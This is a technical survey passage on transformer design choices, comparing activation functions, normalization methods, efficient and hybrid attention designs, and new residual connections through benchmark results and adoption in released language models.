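According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), GELU became the standard choice after early language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used it. But it only matched ReLU's final loss in the 2021 test by Narang and colleagues, where ELU and SELU did much worse (1.932 and 1.948, against 1.838). This may be because both give large negative outputs for strongly negative inputs, so a unit never really switches off. SELU's inventors also designed it to keep values at a standard size without normalization layers, which transformers already have. The test did not include Mish, but Mish is so similar to Swish that a large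 difference would be surprising.

Changing the curve achieved little, but using the same curves as gates helped every time.

| Function | Final loss alone | Final loss as a gate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.838 | 1.803 | 0.035 |
| GELU | 1.838 | 1.792 | 0.046 |
| Swish | 1.847 | 1.789 | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid | 1.867 | 1.814 | 0.053 |

A gated layer multiplies two weighted sums of its input, so one feature can control how much of another gets through. An ungated layer can only approximate this product by adding the outputs of many activation functions. LiGLU, which multiplies the two sums without applying a nonlinear function to either, reached 1.798, better than every ungated function in the study. This suggests that the multiplication matters more than the nonlinearity.

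Extra parameters do not explain these gains, because the gated layers had two thirds of the ungated layers' inner width, as in Shazeer's original test, to keep the parameter counts equal. An ungated function compared with SwiGLU therefore gets 1.5 times SwiGLU's width.

### Challengers to SwiGLU

Squared ReLU, max(0, x)², has no separate gate, but it equals max(0, x) · x, which is a gated ReLU layer whose two paths share one weight matrix. It produced one of the six nominal gains over SwiGLU-based models in Zhao and colleagues' test. NVIDIA used it in Nemotron-4 340B (2024) and Nemotron-H (2025).

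xIELU extends squared ReLU to negative inputs:

xIELU(x) = αₚx² + 0.5x if x > 0, otherwise αₙ(eˣ − 1 − x) + 0.5x

In xIELU, each layer learns its own αₚ and αₙ. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe using it in Apertus, an open Swiss language model. In tests on models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, they replaced SwiGLU with xIELU and widened the layer from 8,192 to 12,288. The loss fell from 2.037 to 1.997, the largest gain from any single change they tested. They then used xIELU in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

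That gain is several times larger than typical seed noise, but xIELU's inventors, Huang and Schlag, were on the Apertus team, so the result isn't independent confirmation. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that matched the loss of OLMo 2, another open model, with 30% fewer tokens. That comparison also changed the optimizer, the normalization and the loss function, so it can't isolate the activation's effect.

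Moonshot chose a different replacement for Kimi K3, its model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Sigmoid Tanh Unit (SiTU) is SwiGLU with a cap on each path. If g and u are the values on the two paths, the formulas, with the constants that *GC-MoE K3* (2026) lists for SiTU, are:

SwiGLU: g · sigmoid(g) · u

SiTU: 4 tanh(g/4) · sigmoid(g) · 25 tanh(u/25)

When g and u are both 1, SwiGLU and SiTU give nearly the same output, 0.73 and 0.72. When both are 40, SwiGLU gives 1,600 and SiTU gives 92, and SiTU's output can never exceed 100. Moonshot's announcement of the model, *Kimi K3* (2026), credits SiTU with better control of activations and lists it among the changes that made training stable at this size, but doesn't compare it with SwiGLU.

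An outside comparison in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found no gain in quality from SiTU. The two models had 393 million parameters, were trained on 10 billion tokens, and differed only in whether they used SiTU. With it, perplexity rose from 16.71 to 16.95 and average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 49.4% to 44.8%. About 95% of the fall in accuracy came from three tests of finding a planted fact in a long text. Scores on such tests can be erratic; on the hardest of the three, for example, another model in the study scored 25.8% with 340 million parameters and 2.6% with 1.3 billion. The rise in perplexity equals about 0.015 in loss, not much more than the difference two random seeds might produce.

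In the experiment, SiTU lowered the largest activation by only 8%. That is weak evidence about a model seven thousand times larger, where extreme values may be a much bigger problem. Still, the public case for SiTU depends on Moonshot's statement. Adopting SiTU also took engineering work. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running language models, reports that no existing code for mixture-of-experts layers worked with K3 without changes, partly because of SiTU.

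### What to normalize, and where

With μ for the mean of a vector's entries and σ for their standard deviation, LayerNorm is:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

RMSNorm drops LayerNorm's mean μ and bias b, and divides by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation. With every gain gᵢ at 1 and every bias bᵢ at 0, LayerNorm turns (1, 3, 5, 7) into (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), while RMSNorm turns it into (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53), which keeps the ratios between entries. In the 2021 test, RMSNorm trained about 5% faster than LayerNorm. The Apertus team chose RMSNorm for its efficiency and considers the two equal in quality.

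The learned scale g makes the network easier to train, though it does not let the network represent anything new, because the matrix that follows could absorb it. In a model with a billion parameters, these scales make up less than 0.01% of the total. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, removed g from a model with 120 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.028, or by 0.015 after they retuned the learning rate.

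If f is an attention or feed-forward layer, the main options for placing the normalization are:

After (2017): x ← Norm(x + f(x))

Before: x ← x + f(Norm(x))

Sandwich: x ← x + Norm(f(Norm(x)))

In the 2017 layout, every layer normalizes everything on the residual path. Normalizing before f keeps that path free of normalization, which makes deep networks easier to train. The sandwich layout also limits how much each layer can add to the path. Google's Gemma 3 uses the sandwich layout, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of it in a 400-billion-parameter model.

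QK-Norm normalizes each query q and key k before attention compares them:

score = Norm(q) · Norm(k) / √dₖ

When QK-Norm uses RMSNorm with 128-dimensional keys, an attention score cannot exceed √128, or about 11.3, before the learned scales apply. Without QK-Norm, scores can keep growing during training. Once one score is 20 higher than the rest, softmax gives that token almost all the weight. Small changes to the scores then barely affect the output, so the head receives almost no training signal through them. Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Apertus use QK-Norm.

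### Attempts to remove normalization

Fixup (2019) replaces normalization with carefully scaled starting weights. ReZero (2020) multiplies each layer's output by a learned number that starts at zero:

x ← x + α · f(x), with α = 0 at the start

Fixup and ReZero remove normalization layers. The network starts by passing its input through unchanged and brings in each layer gradually. Narang and colleagues measured final pretraining losses of 2.067 for Fixup and 1.939 for ReZero, compared with 1.838 for the baseline. Adding LayerNorm back to ReZero lowered its loss to 1.858. Both methods did badly in pretraining but came within about 0.3 points of the baseline in translation quality, so they may work for some tasks. Fixup also ran 16% slower than the network with normalization.

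Dynamic Tanh, or DyT (2025), and its successor Derf (2026) replace normalization with a function of each entry on its own:

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

Derf(x) = γ · erf(αx + s) + β

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve like tanh but levels off sooner. RMSNorm needs the sum of squares over a whole vector, so when developers split the vector across chips, the chips must exchange numbers at every normalization. DyT and Derf avoid this exchange. On eight chips, DyT's calculation was 9.4 times as fast as RMSNorm's, though normalization is only a small part of training.

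*Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, April 2026) tested all three with two optimizers, on models with a billion parameters and three seeds per combination. The table shows the loss after 1,000 steps.

| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.883 | 3.322 |
| DyT | 4.201 | 3.541 |
| Derf | 4.192 | 4.289 |

DyT and Derf trailed RMSNorm by almost the same amount with AdamW, 0.32 and 0.31. With Muon, DyT's gap shrank to 0.22 and Derf's grew to 0.97. Testing only with AdamW would have made them look about equally good.

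Abouzeid traced the difference to how fast the weights grow. By step 950, one of the weight matrices in the last layer was 2.2 times as large with Muon as with AdamW, so Derf received much larger inputs. In that layer, 83% of Derf's outputs were at the flat ends of its curve, compared with 10% under AdamW. Inputs of 10 and 100 both produce almost exactly 1, so the difference between them is lost. Lowering the starting value of α from 0.5 to 0.3 kept more inputs on the sloping part of the curve and reduced Derf's loss with Muon to 3.511, slightly better than DyT. The same change made Derf a little worse with AdamW.

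These gaps may differ in size in full training runs, because the models saw only about one token per parameter and Abouzeid did not tune the learning rate for each combination. In a single-seed check, halving Muon's learning rate cut Derf's gap from 0.95 to 0.28, so the learning rate explains part of the gap. RMSNorm had the lowest loss with both optimizers, and neither DyT nor Derf came close enough for its faster calculation to justify the higher loss.

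### When stability matters more than loss

QK-Norm lowers loss only slightly. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (March 2026) compares a baseline, a network with QK-Norm, and a network with both QK-Norm and gated attention, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Gated attention multiplies the output of each attention head by a learned gate. In models with 208 million parameters, QK-Norm lowered the loss by 0.013, and the two changes together lowered it by 0.023. As the models grew, the combination's compute saving peaked at about 1.15 times and then shrank.

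Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend, but their result at 3 billion parameters depends on a single baseline run. The March result is more convincing because it covers four model sizes with tuned learning rates.

In the largest models of the March comparison, the output of the feed-forward layers spiked at around 110 billion training tokens in the baseline. It also spiked with QK-Norm alone. It stayed steady only in the network with both QK-Norm and gated attention, so the stability benefit in this experiment came from adding gated attention. The optimizer held the size of the weight matrices fixed, which may have made QK-Norm less useful than usual.

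A component that prevents such spikes can be worth having even if it doesn't lower the loss. Suppose a training run should take 60 days, but five spikes each force the engineers to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat three days of work. The run then takes 75 days, so preventing the spikes would save as much time as making training 1.25 times faster. Short tests can't detect this benefit. Zhao and colleagues' runs ended at 23 billion tokens, and the spike in the March study came after almost five times as many.

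Stability can also make lower-precision arithmetic possible. Hernández-Cano and colleagues switched to 8-bit numbers late in the training of Apertus, which raised throughput by about 26%. After roughly 300 billion tokens the loss jumped, and they had to switch back. They had looked for ways to prevent extreme activations to avoid this problem, but did not consider any safe enough to use in time.

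QK-Norm can help stabilize training, but it is not the only way to do so. Moonshot clipped the query and key weights instead, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

### The count

This count covers 17 proposals. The nine activations are GELU, Swish, Mish, ELU, SELU, squared ReLU, xIELU, SiTU and gated units (counted as one). The eight normalization changes are RMSNorm, normalizing before each layer, the sandwich layout, QK-Norm, Fixup, ReZero, DyT and Derf.

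| Level | Rule | Activations | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicates | A re-evaluation found a gain, before correction for multiple tests | 2 of 7 tested: gated units, squared ReLU | 3 of 7 tested: RMSNorm, sandwich, QK-Norm |
| Transfers | The gain also appeared in another group's code or in translation | 1: gated units | 2: RMSNorm, QK-Norm |
| Holds at scale | With tuned learning rates, the gain did not shrink as compute grew | 0 | 0 |
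| Adopted | A large released language model used it | 5: GELU, gated units, squared ReLU, xIELU, SiTU | 4: RMSNorm, normalizing before, sandwich, QK-Norm |
| Retained | Later models still used it in 2025 or 2026 | 2: gated units, squared ReLU | 4: the same four |

The zeros at the third level are mostly due to missing tests, since only QK-Norm had a suitable one. GELU dropped out of the last row because gated units replaced it. xIELU and SiTU are too new to judge.

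All five proposals that replicated were also retained, but this is limited evidence for the value of testing. Large models were already using squared ReLU, QK-Norm and the sandwich layout before the 2026 re-evaluation, so its results did not predict their adoption. Nine of the 17 proposals were adopted, a far higher rate than for new proposals in general, because most of the 17 are well known, and some became well known by being adopted. Five adoptions among Kunc and Kléma's 400 activation functions would be a rate of about 1%.

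## Have models without full softmax attention caught up?

Developers have a strong reason to replace attention, because it is the only standard component whose computation per token grows with the length of the text. Since about 2019, researchers have proposed versions that need less computation. Few large language models used one in 2023, but by September 2026 most new open models did. Almost all of these models still use softmax, either by mixing the more efficient version with softmax attention or by applying softmax to a selection of tokens.

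### What full attention costs

Softmax attention compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

How much this matters depends on the length. In a LLaMA-style block with vectors of width d, the weight matrices contain about 12d² numbers, and passing a token through them takes about 24d² operations. In a text of n tokens, comparing keys and averaging values takes another 2nd operations per token on average. The ratio between the two is:

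2nd / 24d² = n / 12d

In the smallest LLaMA model, d is 4,096. At the model's maximum length of 2,048 tokens, attention's comparisons add only 4% to the rest of the computation. At a million tokens, the comparisons would take about 20 times as much computation as everything else.

The model also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, because recomputing them for every new token would be far too slow. The smallest LLaMA stores 4,096 numbers for keys and 4,096 for values in each of its 32 blocks, at two bytes per number:

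2 × 4,096 × 32 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 megabytes per token

A text of 128,000 tokens therefore needs 67 gigabytes, about five times the size of the model's weights, and a million tokens would need 524 gigabytes. Every user with a different text needs a separate store.

Grouped-query attention with four heads per set of keys and values would cut the 524 gigabytes to 131. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Both are still full attention, because the stored data grows with every token and each token attends to all the earlier ones.

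### The designs of 2020

Three well-known designs from 2020 tried to avoid comparing every query with every key. Reformer sorts similar queries and keys into the same buckets and compares them only within a bucket. Linformer compresses the keys and values of the whole text into a fixed number of summaries. Performer approximates softmax with a formula that lets the model add up the keys and values once for all queries.

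Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) created the *Long Range Arena* benchmark to compare models without full softmax attention on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. Its tasks include evaluating nested lists of operations and classifying images pixel by pixel. The standard transformer averaged 54.4% on five tasks. Of ten more efficient designs, only BigBird did better, with 55.0%. Performer and Linformer each scored 51.4%, and Reformer scored 50.7%. None of the eleven models did better than guessing on a sixth task.

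A year later, a new design called S4 averaged more than 80% and solved the sixth task. But Amos, Berant and Gupta found in *Never Train from Scratch* (2023) that standard transformers could match S4 if first pretrained on the task's own data. Much of S4's lead had come from training every model from random weights on a small dataset, as the benchmark did. Language models train on vast amounts of text, so the benchmark was a poor guide to which design would suit them.

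In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay and colleagues trained ten designs at several sizes and found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another. Performer improved less with size than the standard transformer did.

Few of these ideas reached large language models at the time, and the main exceptions used fixed patterns. GPT-3 alternated full-attention layers with layers limited to nearby tokens, and Mistral 7B (2023) limited every layer to a sliding window of recent tokens. With texts of about 2,000 tokens, even a replacement for the comparisons that required no computation would have saved only about 4% of the total in a model like the smallest LLaMA. FlashAttention (2022) then made exact attention much faster by reorganizing the calculation so that chips never stored the full table of scores. More efficient attention became attractive again when developers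 wanted models to read whole code repositories and reason over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention replaces the growing store with a single matrix W per head. Each token adds its value v to the matrix under its key k, and later tokens read the matrix with their query q:

W ← W + v kᵀ

output = W q

If k has length 1, multiplying v kᵀ by k returns v, so a query that resembles k retrieves roughly the right value. With keys and values of 128 numbers, W has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. Full attention needs that much memory for 64 tokens, while W stays the same size even for a million tokens.

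The drawback is that values stored under similar keys interfere with each other. Suppose a model stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 5 under the similar key (0.6, 0.8). Simple addition gives W = (13, 4), so the first key returns 13 instead of 10, and the second returns 11 instead of 5.

The delta rule reduces this error. Before writing, the model checks what W already returns for the new key and adds only the difference:

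W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

Here β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. In the example, W is (10, 0) after the first value is stored and returns 6 for the second key. The correct value is 5, so the result is too high by 1. With β = 1, the model subtracts 1 times the second key from W, which gives W = (9.4, −0.8).

| | Correct value | Simple addition | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key returns | 10 | 13 | 9.4 |
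| Second key returns | 5 | 11 | 5 |

The delta rule also lets a model replace a stored value. If a program sets x to 3 and later to 7, a model that simply adds the new value to the old one returns 10 for x, while a model that uses the delta rule returns 7.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) describes how later designs extend this rule. DeltaNet uses it unchanged. Gated DeltaNet first multiplies the whole matrix by a number below 1, so old information fades. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from Moonshot, uses a separate fading rate for each entry of the key, so some features can last longer than others. The delta rule for linear attention dates from 2021 but became practical for large models only in 2024, when Yang and colleagues found a way to train such layers on many tokens in parallel.

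Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, descends from S4 and reached a similar design from the mathematics of physical systems. Its layers keep a state h that they update with each input x:

h ← Ah + Bx

output = Ch

In Mamba, A, B and C depend on the current token, so the layer can keep an important name and discard filler words. Gu and Dao later showed that Mamba-2 and linear attention belong to the same mathematical family.

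### Why some attention stays

A fixed-size memory is bad at retrieving exact details from a long text. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model with a state of 64 numbers failed 99.4% of exact lookups, and that adding one full-attention layer eliminated the errors. The added layer's memory grows with the text, so the two models did not have equal memory.

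Chen and colleagues also prove that no fixed-size state can hold an unlimited number of unrelated facts. The largest models are far from that limit. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each KDA head in Kimi K3 keeps one 128 × 128 matrix. The Kimi model card lists 69 KDA layers and 96 heads, so the matrices contain about 109 million numbers, or 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 130,000 carry at most 17 million bits. Interference between stored facts is probably the more serious problem in practice, because a head with 128-number keys can keep at most 128 keys fully separate.

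NVIDIA made the most informative early comparison at a realistic size. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba-2 model matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying from the prompt or learning from examples in it. A hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. Mamba's creators, Gu and Dao, were co-authors, so the test was not fully independent.

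Most developers of hybrids fix the ratio of attention layers to linear ones before training, but they can also convert a finished transformer. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, in which engineers replace all the attention layers with linear ones and train the new model to imitate the original. They then restore attention one layer at a time and keep it where it brings the two models' predictions closest together.

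### Selecting tokens

Sparse attention keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens but reads only some of them. According to *The Sparse Attention Landscape* (Zhang, 2026), it was a research curiosity for years, until DeepSeek published a version that models could use from the start of training.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company introduced in DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), chooses the tokens with a small extra network called an indexer. For the current token t and each earlier token s, the indexer computes a score:

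score(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over a few small heads j, each with its own query qⱼ and weight wⱼ. The indexer is trained to give higher scores to the tokens that full attention would weight most. The model then applies ordinary softmax attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, about 0.2% of a million-token text.

The indexer still compares each new token with every earlier one, so its work grows with the length of the text, though each comparison takes far less computation than in full attention. The model must also store all the keys and values, because a token it skips now may matter later. Sparse selection therefore saves mostly computation, while linear attention saves both computation and memory.

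| Type of layer | Memory for earlier tokens | Exact lookup of an earlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Grows with the text | Any token |
| Sliding window | Fixed | Only recent tokens |
| Linear attention or Mamba | Fixed | Unreliable |
| Learned selection | Grows with the text | Any token that the indexer selects |

### MiniMax changes course twice

The Chinese company MiniMax has released large models with three different kinds of attention. MiniMax-M1 (June 2025), with 456 billion parameters, has seven layers of Lightning Attention, a linear design, for every softmax layer. MiniMax reported that M1 used a quarter as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 100,000 tokens, which helps a model that reasons at length before answering.

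A few months later, the company released MiniMax-M2 with full attention in every layer. Its blog post *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025) explains the choice. The company's earlier hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks, but at larger scale they were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. The team had not seen this weakness in smaller tests, and finding such problems in advance takes a lot of computation.

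Software was another obstacle. Many requests to a language model begin with the same long text, such as a set of instructions or a code repository. With full attention, a server can store the keys and values of that text and reuse them up to the point where a new request differs. A linear layer keeps only its current matrix, which mixes everything read so far, so the server can resume only from points where it saved a copy. MiniMax also found linear layers more sensitive to low-precision storage.

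MiniMax's experience is useful evidence because the company returned to full attention after training and releasing a very large hybrid model. In the terms used for other components, MiniMax adopted Lightning Attention but did not retain it. However, M1 and M2 differ in much more than attention, so comparing their scores would not show how much Lightning Attention hurt performance.

MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) has 428 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues list three layers with full attention and 57 with MiniMax Sparse Attention, which selects blocks of tokens. MiniMax returned to attention that needs less compute, but chose a kind that keeps every token available. This choice fits the weakness MiniMax had reported, since a model that combines facts from different parts of a text needs to look up each one.

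### Kimi's claim to beat full attention

Moonshot reached the opposite conclusion about linear attention around the time MiniMax released M2. Its technical report, *Kimi Linear* (2025), claims that a hybrid outperformed full attention in fair comparisons for the first time, on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The model had 48 billion parameters and used three linear-attention (KDA) layers for every full-attention layer. After training on 1.4 trillion tokens, it scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 84.3 on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts. A full-attention model trained in the same way scored lower on both.

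MiniMax and Moonshot tested different designs. MiniMax's M1 used Lightning Attention, which adds new information without the delta rule's correction, and had one full-attention layer in every eight. Moonshot's Kimi Linear used the delta rule and had one in every four. Either difference could explain why MiniMax found a weakness and Moonshot did not.

Moonshot then used KDA in Kimi K3 (July 2026), a model almost sixty times larger. K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers, so its cache of past tokens grows about a quarter as fast as it would if every layer used MLA. Moonshot claims in its announcement that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computation into performance. This figure also includes the effects of new residual connections, a new mixture-of-experts design and better data, so it does not measure KDA's effect alone.

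Cerruti and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested KDA against full attention independently of Moonshot. They trained models with about 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The table shows the final loss of the models they trained with Muon. The hybrids mix linear and softmax attention layers.

| Design | Linear layers only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 2.334 | 2.299 |
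| Gated DeltaNet | 2.397 | 2.321 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 2.290 | 2.273 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 2.415 | 2.345 |

The softmax transformer reached a loss of 2.349. The KDA hybrid beat it by 0.076, and even the model with only KDA layers beat it by 0.059. Each result comes from a single run, but random seeds change the loss of a model this size by only about 0.01, so chance probably doesn't explain either gap. Unequal tuning probably doesn't either, because all the designs worked best with Muon at similar learning rates. The Gated DeltaNet-2 hybrid's lead of 0.004 could easily be noise.

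Every hybrid did better than its purely linear version, and two of the four purely linear models did worse than softmax attention. This agrees with NVIDIA's result that mixing softmax attention with other layers works more reliably than replacing it entirely.

The results within the linear family are less clear. The original DeltaNet beat both Gated DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet-2, which their inventors had presented as improvements on it. Schlag, who helped run the comparison, also co-invented DeltaNet. The ranking may therefore depend on details of the code or settings.

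KDA had an advantage in loss, but the KDA hybrid processed about 11% fewer tokens per second in training than the softmax model. At 4,096 tokens, full attention still takes little compute, and linear layers save time only with longer texts. With 32,000 tokens, a training step took 3.37 seconds for softmax, 1.56 for a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 0.96 for a purely linear Gated DeltaNet model.

A lower loss on short texts is also little evidence that a model avoids the weakness MiniMax reported. Zhao and colleagues had found attention variants whose loss looked acceptable but whose accuracy was many points lower. The Russian company Yandex describes a similar problem in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Ranking models by loss on held-out training documents gave only 42% agreement with ranking them by benchmark scores. Using loss on selected programming texts instead raised agreement to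 94%.

Yandex is the second outside group to find KDA better than Gated DeltaNet. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. Yandex did not report a comparison with full attention, so the only outside support for Moonshot's larger claim, that a KDA hybrid beats full attention, comes from the single runs at 350 million parameters.

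Some of the software problems MiniMax described are now less serious. For K3, Moonshot contributed code to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that the program now saves copies of the linear layers' state alongside the usual keys and values, so requests that begin with the same long text can reuse them. Other hybrids can use the same code, which makes linear attention easier for the next developer to adopt.

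### What developers use

Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, classified the attention in 58 publicly documented releases from 14 families of language models. They call a model a hybrid if it combines different kinds of attention or memory. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to 22 September.

Their definition groups together quite different designs. It includes models that alternate sliding windows with full attention but leaves out models that use sparse selection in every layer. Sorting the same releases by the layer type that uses the least compute in each model gives a more detailed picture. Models with both linear and sparse layers count as linear here.

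| Kind of attention | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Sliding windows | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sparse attention, no linear layers | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Linear or Mamba-type layers | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 6 | 25 | 27 |

The share of releases with full attention in every layer fell from 13 of 25 to 5 of 27. One of those five is MiniMax-M2, which was released in 2025 but which Tan and colleagues date by its May 2026 technical report. The shift away from full attention in every layer is large, but developers have not agreed on a replacement.

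Six of the nine releases with linear layers in 2026 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the count overstates how many developers made that choice. The other three are Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and MiniCPM-SALA. But Qwen has kept Gated DeltaNet in every generation since Qwen3-Next in September 2025, so Gated DeltaNet has reached the level of retention at Qwen. Tan and colleagues chose the releases by hand and could include only models with public designs, which leaves out the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

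All 15 releases with linear or Mamba-type layers also have attention layers that can look up individual tokens. So do all eleven leading open models that Tan and colleagues examined in September 2026. Five of the eleven contain linear layers, and only K2-Horizon uses full attention throughout. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the field will converge on designs that combine a compressed memory with exact lookup. The current variety of sparse, linear and sliding-window models only partly supports this.

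A hybrid with a few full-attention layers still depends on the component it was meant to replace. At least eight of the 27 releases from 2026 have no full-attention layers and use only sparse attention, or sparse attention with linear layers. A public wager on whether transformers will still be dominant in January 2027 depends partly on whether such models count as transformers.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, is the largest example. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that it keeps K3's 69 KDA layers but replaces all 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), Moonshot did not repeat the pretraining, so it must have added the sparse layers to a model pretrained with full attention. K3.1 Pro scored about 55 on a combined index of benchmarks, compared with 44 for K3. Removing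 full attention evidently did not prevent a large improvement, but Moonshot also greatly increased post-training, which could have hidden a moderate loss from the sparse layers.

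## Why did new residual connections fail a controlled test and still ship?

By 2023, the residual connection was the only part of a transformer block that nobody had successfully replaced. The two main proposed replacements, Hyper-Connections and Attention Residuals, did badly in the 2026 re-evaluation by Zhao and colleagues. Yet DeepSeek-V4 uses a version of Hyper-Connections, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals. The most likely explanation is that the re-evaluation tested altered versions of both.

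### From one running sum to several

A plain residual connection adds each layer's output to a running sum:

x ← x + f(x)

Attention and feed-forward layers count separately here, so a model with 24 blocks has 48 layers. The input to each layer is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, each with a weight of 1. Because the sum grows with depth, later layers must produce larger outputs to have much influence. A layer also cannot receive one earlier output without all the others.

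Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance proposed Hyper-Connections in 2024. The network keeps several running sums, usually four, called streams. If X is a table with one stream per row, each layer updates it like this:

X ← BX + C f(AX)

A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C sets how much of the layer's output goes to each stream, and B mixes the streams with each other. The network learns all three and can adjust them for each token. The layer stays the same size, so the extra arithmetic is negligible.

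The risk comes from B, because the network applies a new B at every layer. Suppose two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and B has rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8). The new values are 8.6 and 4.6, so the total grows by 10%. After 60 such layers, the total would be about 300 times as large. DeepSeek found that training with Hyper-Connections was often unstable in networks with many layers.

DeepSeek's manifold-constrained version, mHC, requires every entry of B to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. With rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the same streams become 7.6 and 4.4, and the total stays at 12. Multiplying many such matrices together never amplifies the signal. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model gets B into this form by making every entry positive, then dividing the columns and the rows by their sums, 20 times over.

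Moonshot's technical report *Attention Residuals* (2026) takes a different approach, in which each layer chooses how much to read from each earlier one:

input to layer l = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, with α = softmax of the scores wₗ · RMSNorm(vᵢ)

Here v₀ is the token's original vector, the other vᵢ are the outputs of earlier layers, and wₗ is a learned vector for layer l. If three sources score 0, 1 and 2, their weights are 9%, 24% and 67%. Keeping every output available is impractical in large training runs, so the block version adds up the outputs within each of about eight groups of layers, and later layers apply the weights to these totals.

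### The conflict

| | Accuracy against baseline, 1.2 billion parameters | Accuracy against baseline, 3 billion | Large model that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Connections | −2.0 points | Training failed | DeepSeek-V4 (as mHC) |
| Attention Residuals | −6.1 points | −6.7 points | Kimi K3 |

Both losses at 1.2 billion parameters are many times larger than the noise floor Zhao and colleagues measured. At 3 billion, the Hyper-Connections model's gradients began to surge around step 15,000, and training collapsed at step 18,300 of 44,000.

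Moonshot, by contrast, reports that the block version of Attention Residuals matches a baseline trained with 1.25 times as much compute. This figure comes from curves fitted to models with 194 to 528 million active parameters. For compute C, measured in units of 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, the curves are:

Baseline: loss = 1.891 × C^(−0.057)

Block Attention Residuals: loss = 1.870 × C^(−0.058)

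At C = 5.6, the loss is 1.714 for the baseline and 1.692 with the new residual connections. The baseline would need C ≈ 7.0 to reach 1.692, which is about 1.25 times as much compute. As with the optimizers, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

Moonshot did not measure this gain in Kimi K3, and its announcement of the model gives only the combined effect of all the changes since K2. DeepSeek-V4 also changed its attention and optimizer along with its residual connections, so we can't tell how much the new connections contributed to either model. The best evidence at a larger size is a pair of 48-billion-parameter models that Moonshot trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The one with Attention Residuals scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other.

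### What the re-evaluation built

Zhao and colleagues built a reduced version of Hyper-Connections with two lanes because their shared code could not support the full method. The fast lane was an ordinary residual connection, and the slow lane kept a moving average of layer outputs, which the model could add back with a learned weight. The reduced version had no equivalent of A or B as the original defines them.

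Most of the benefit comes from learning A and B. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, full Hyper-Connections lowered the loss from 2.811 to 2.779. When the researchers froze A and B at their starting values and trained only C, the loss was 2.804, so more than three quarters of the gain disappeared.

*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, November 2026) explains why. It tested eleven variants in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and found two separate ways to get the gain.

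| What the network learns | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plain residual connection | 1.678 |
| A and C, with no mixing | 1.660 |
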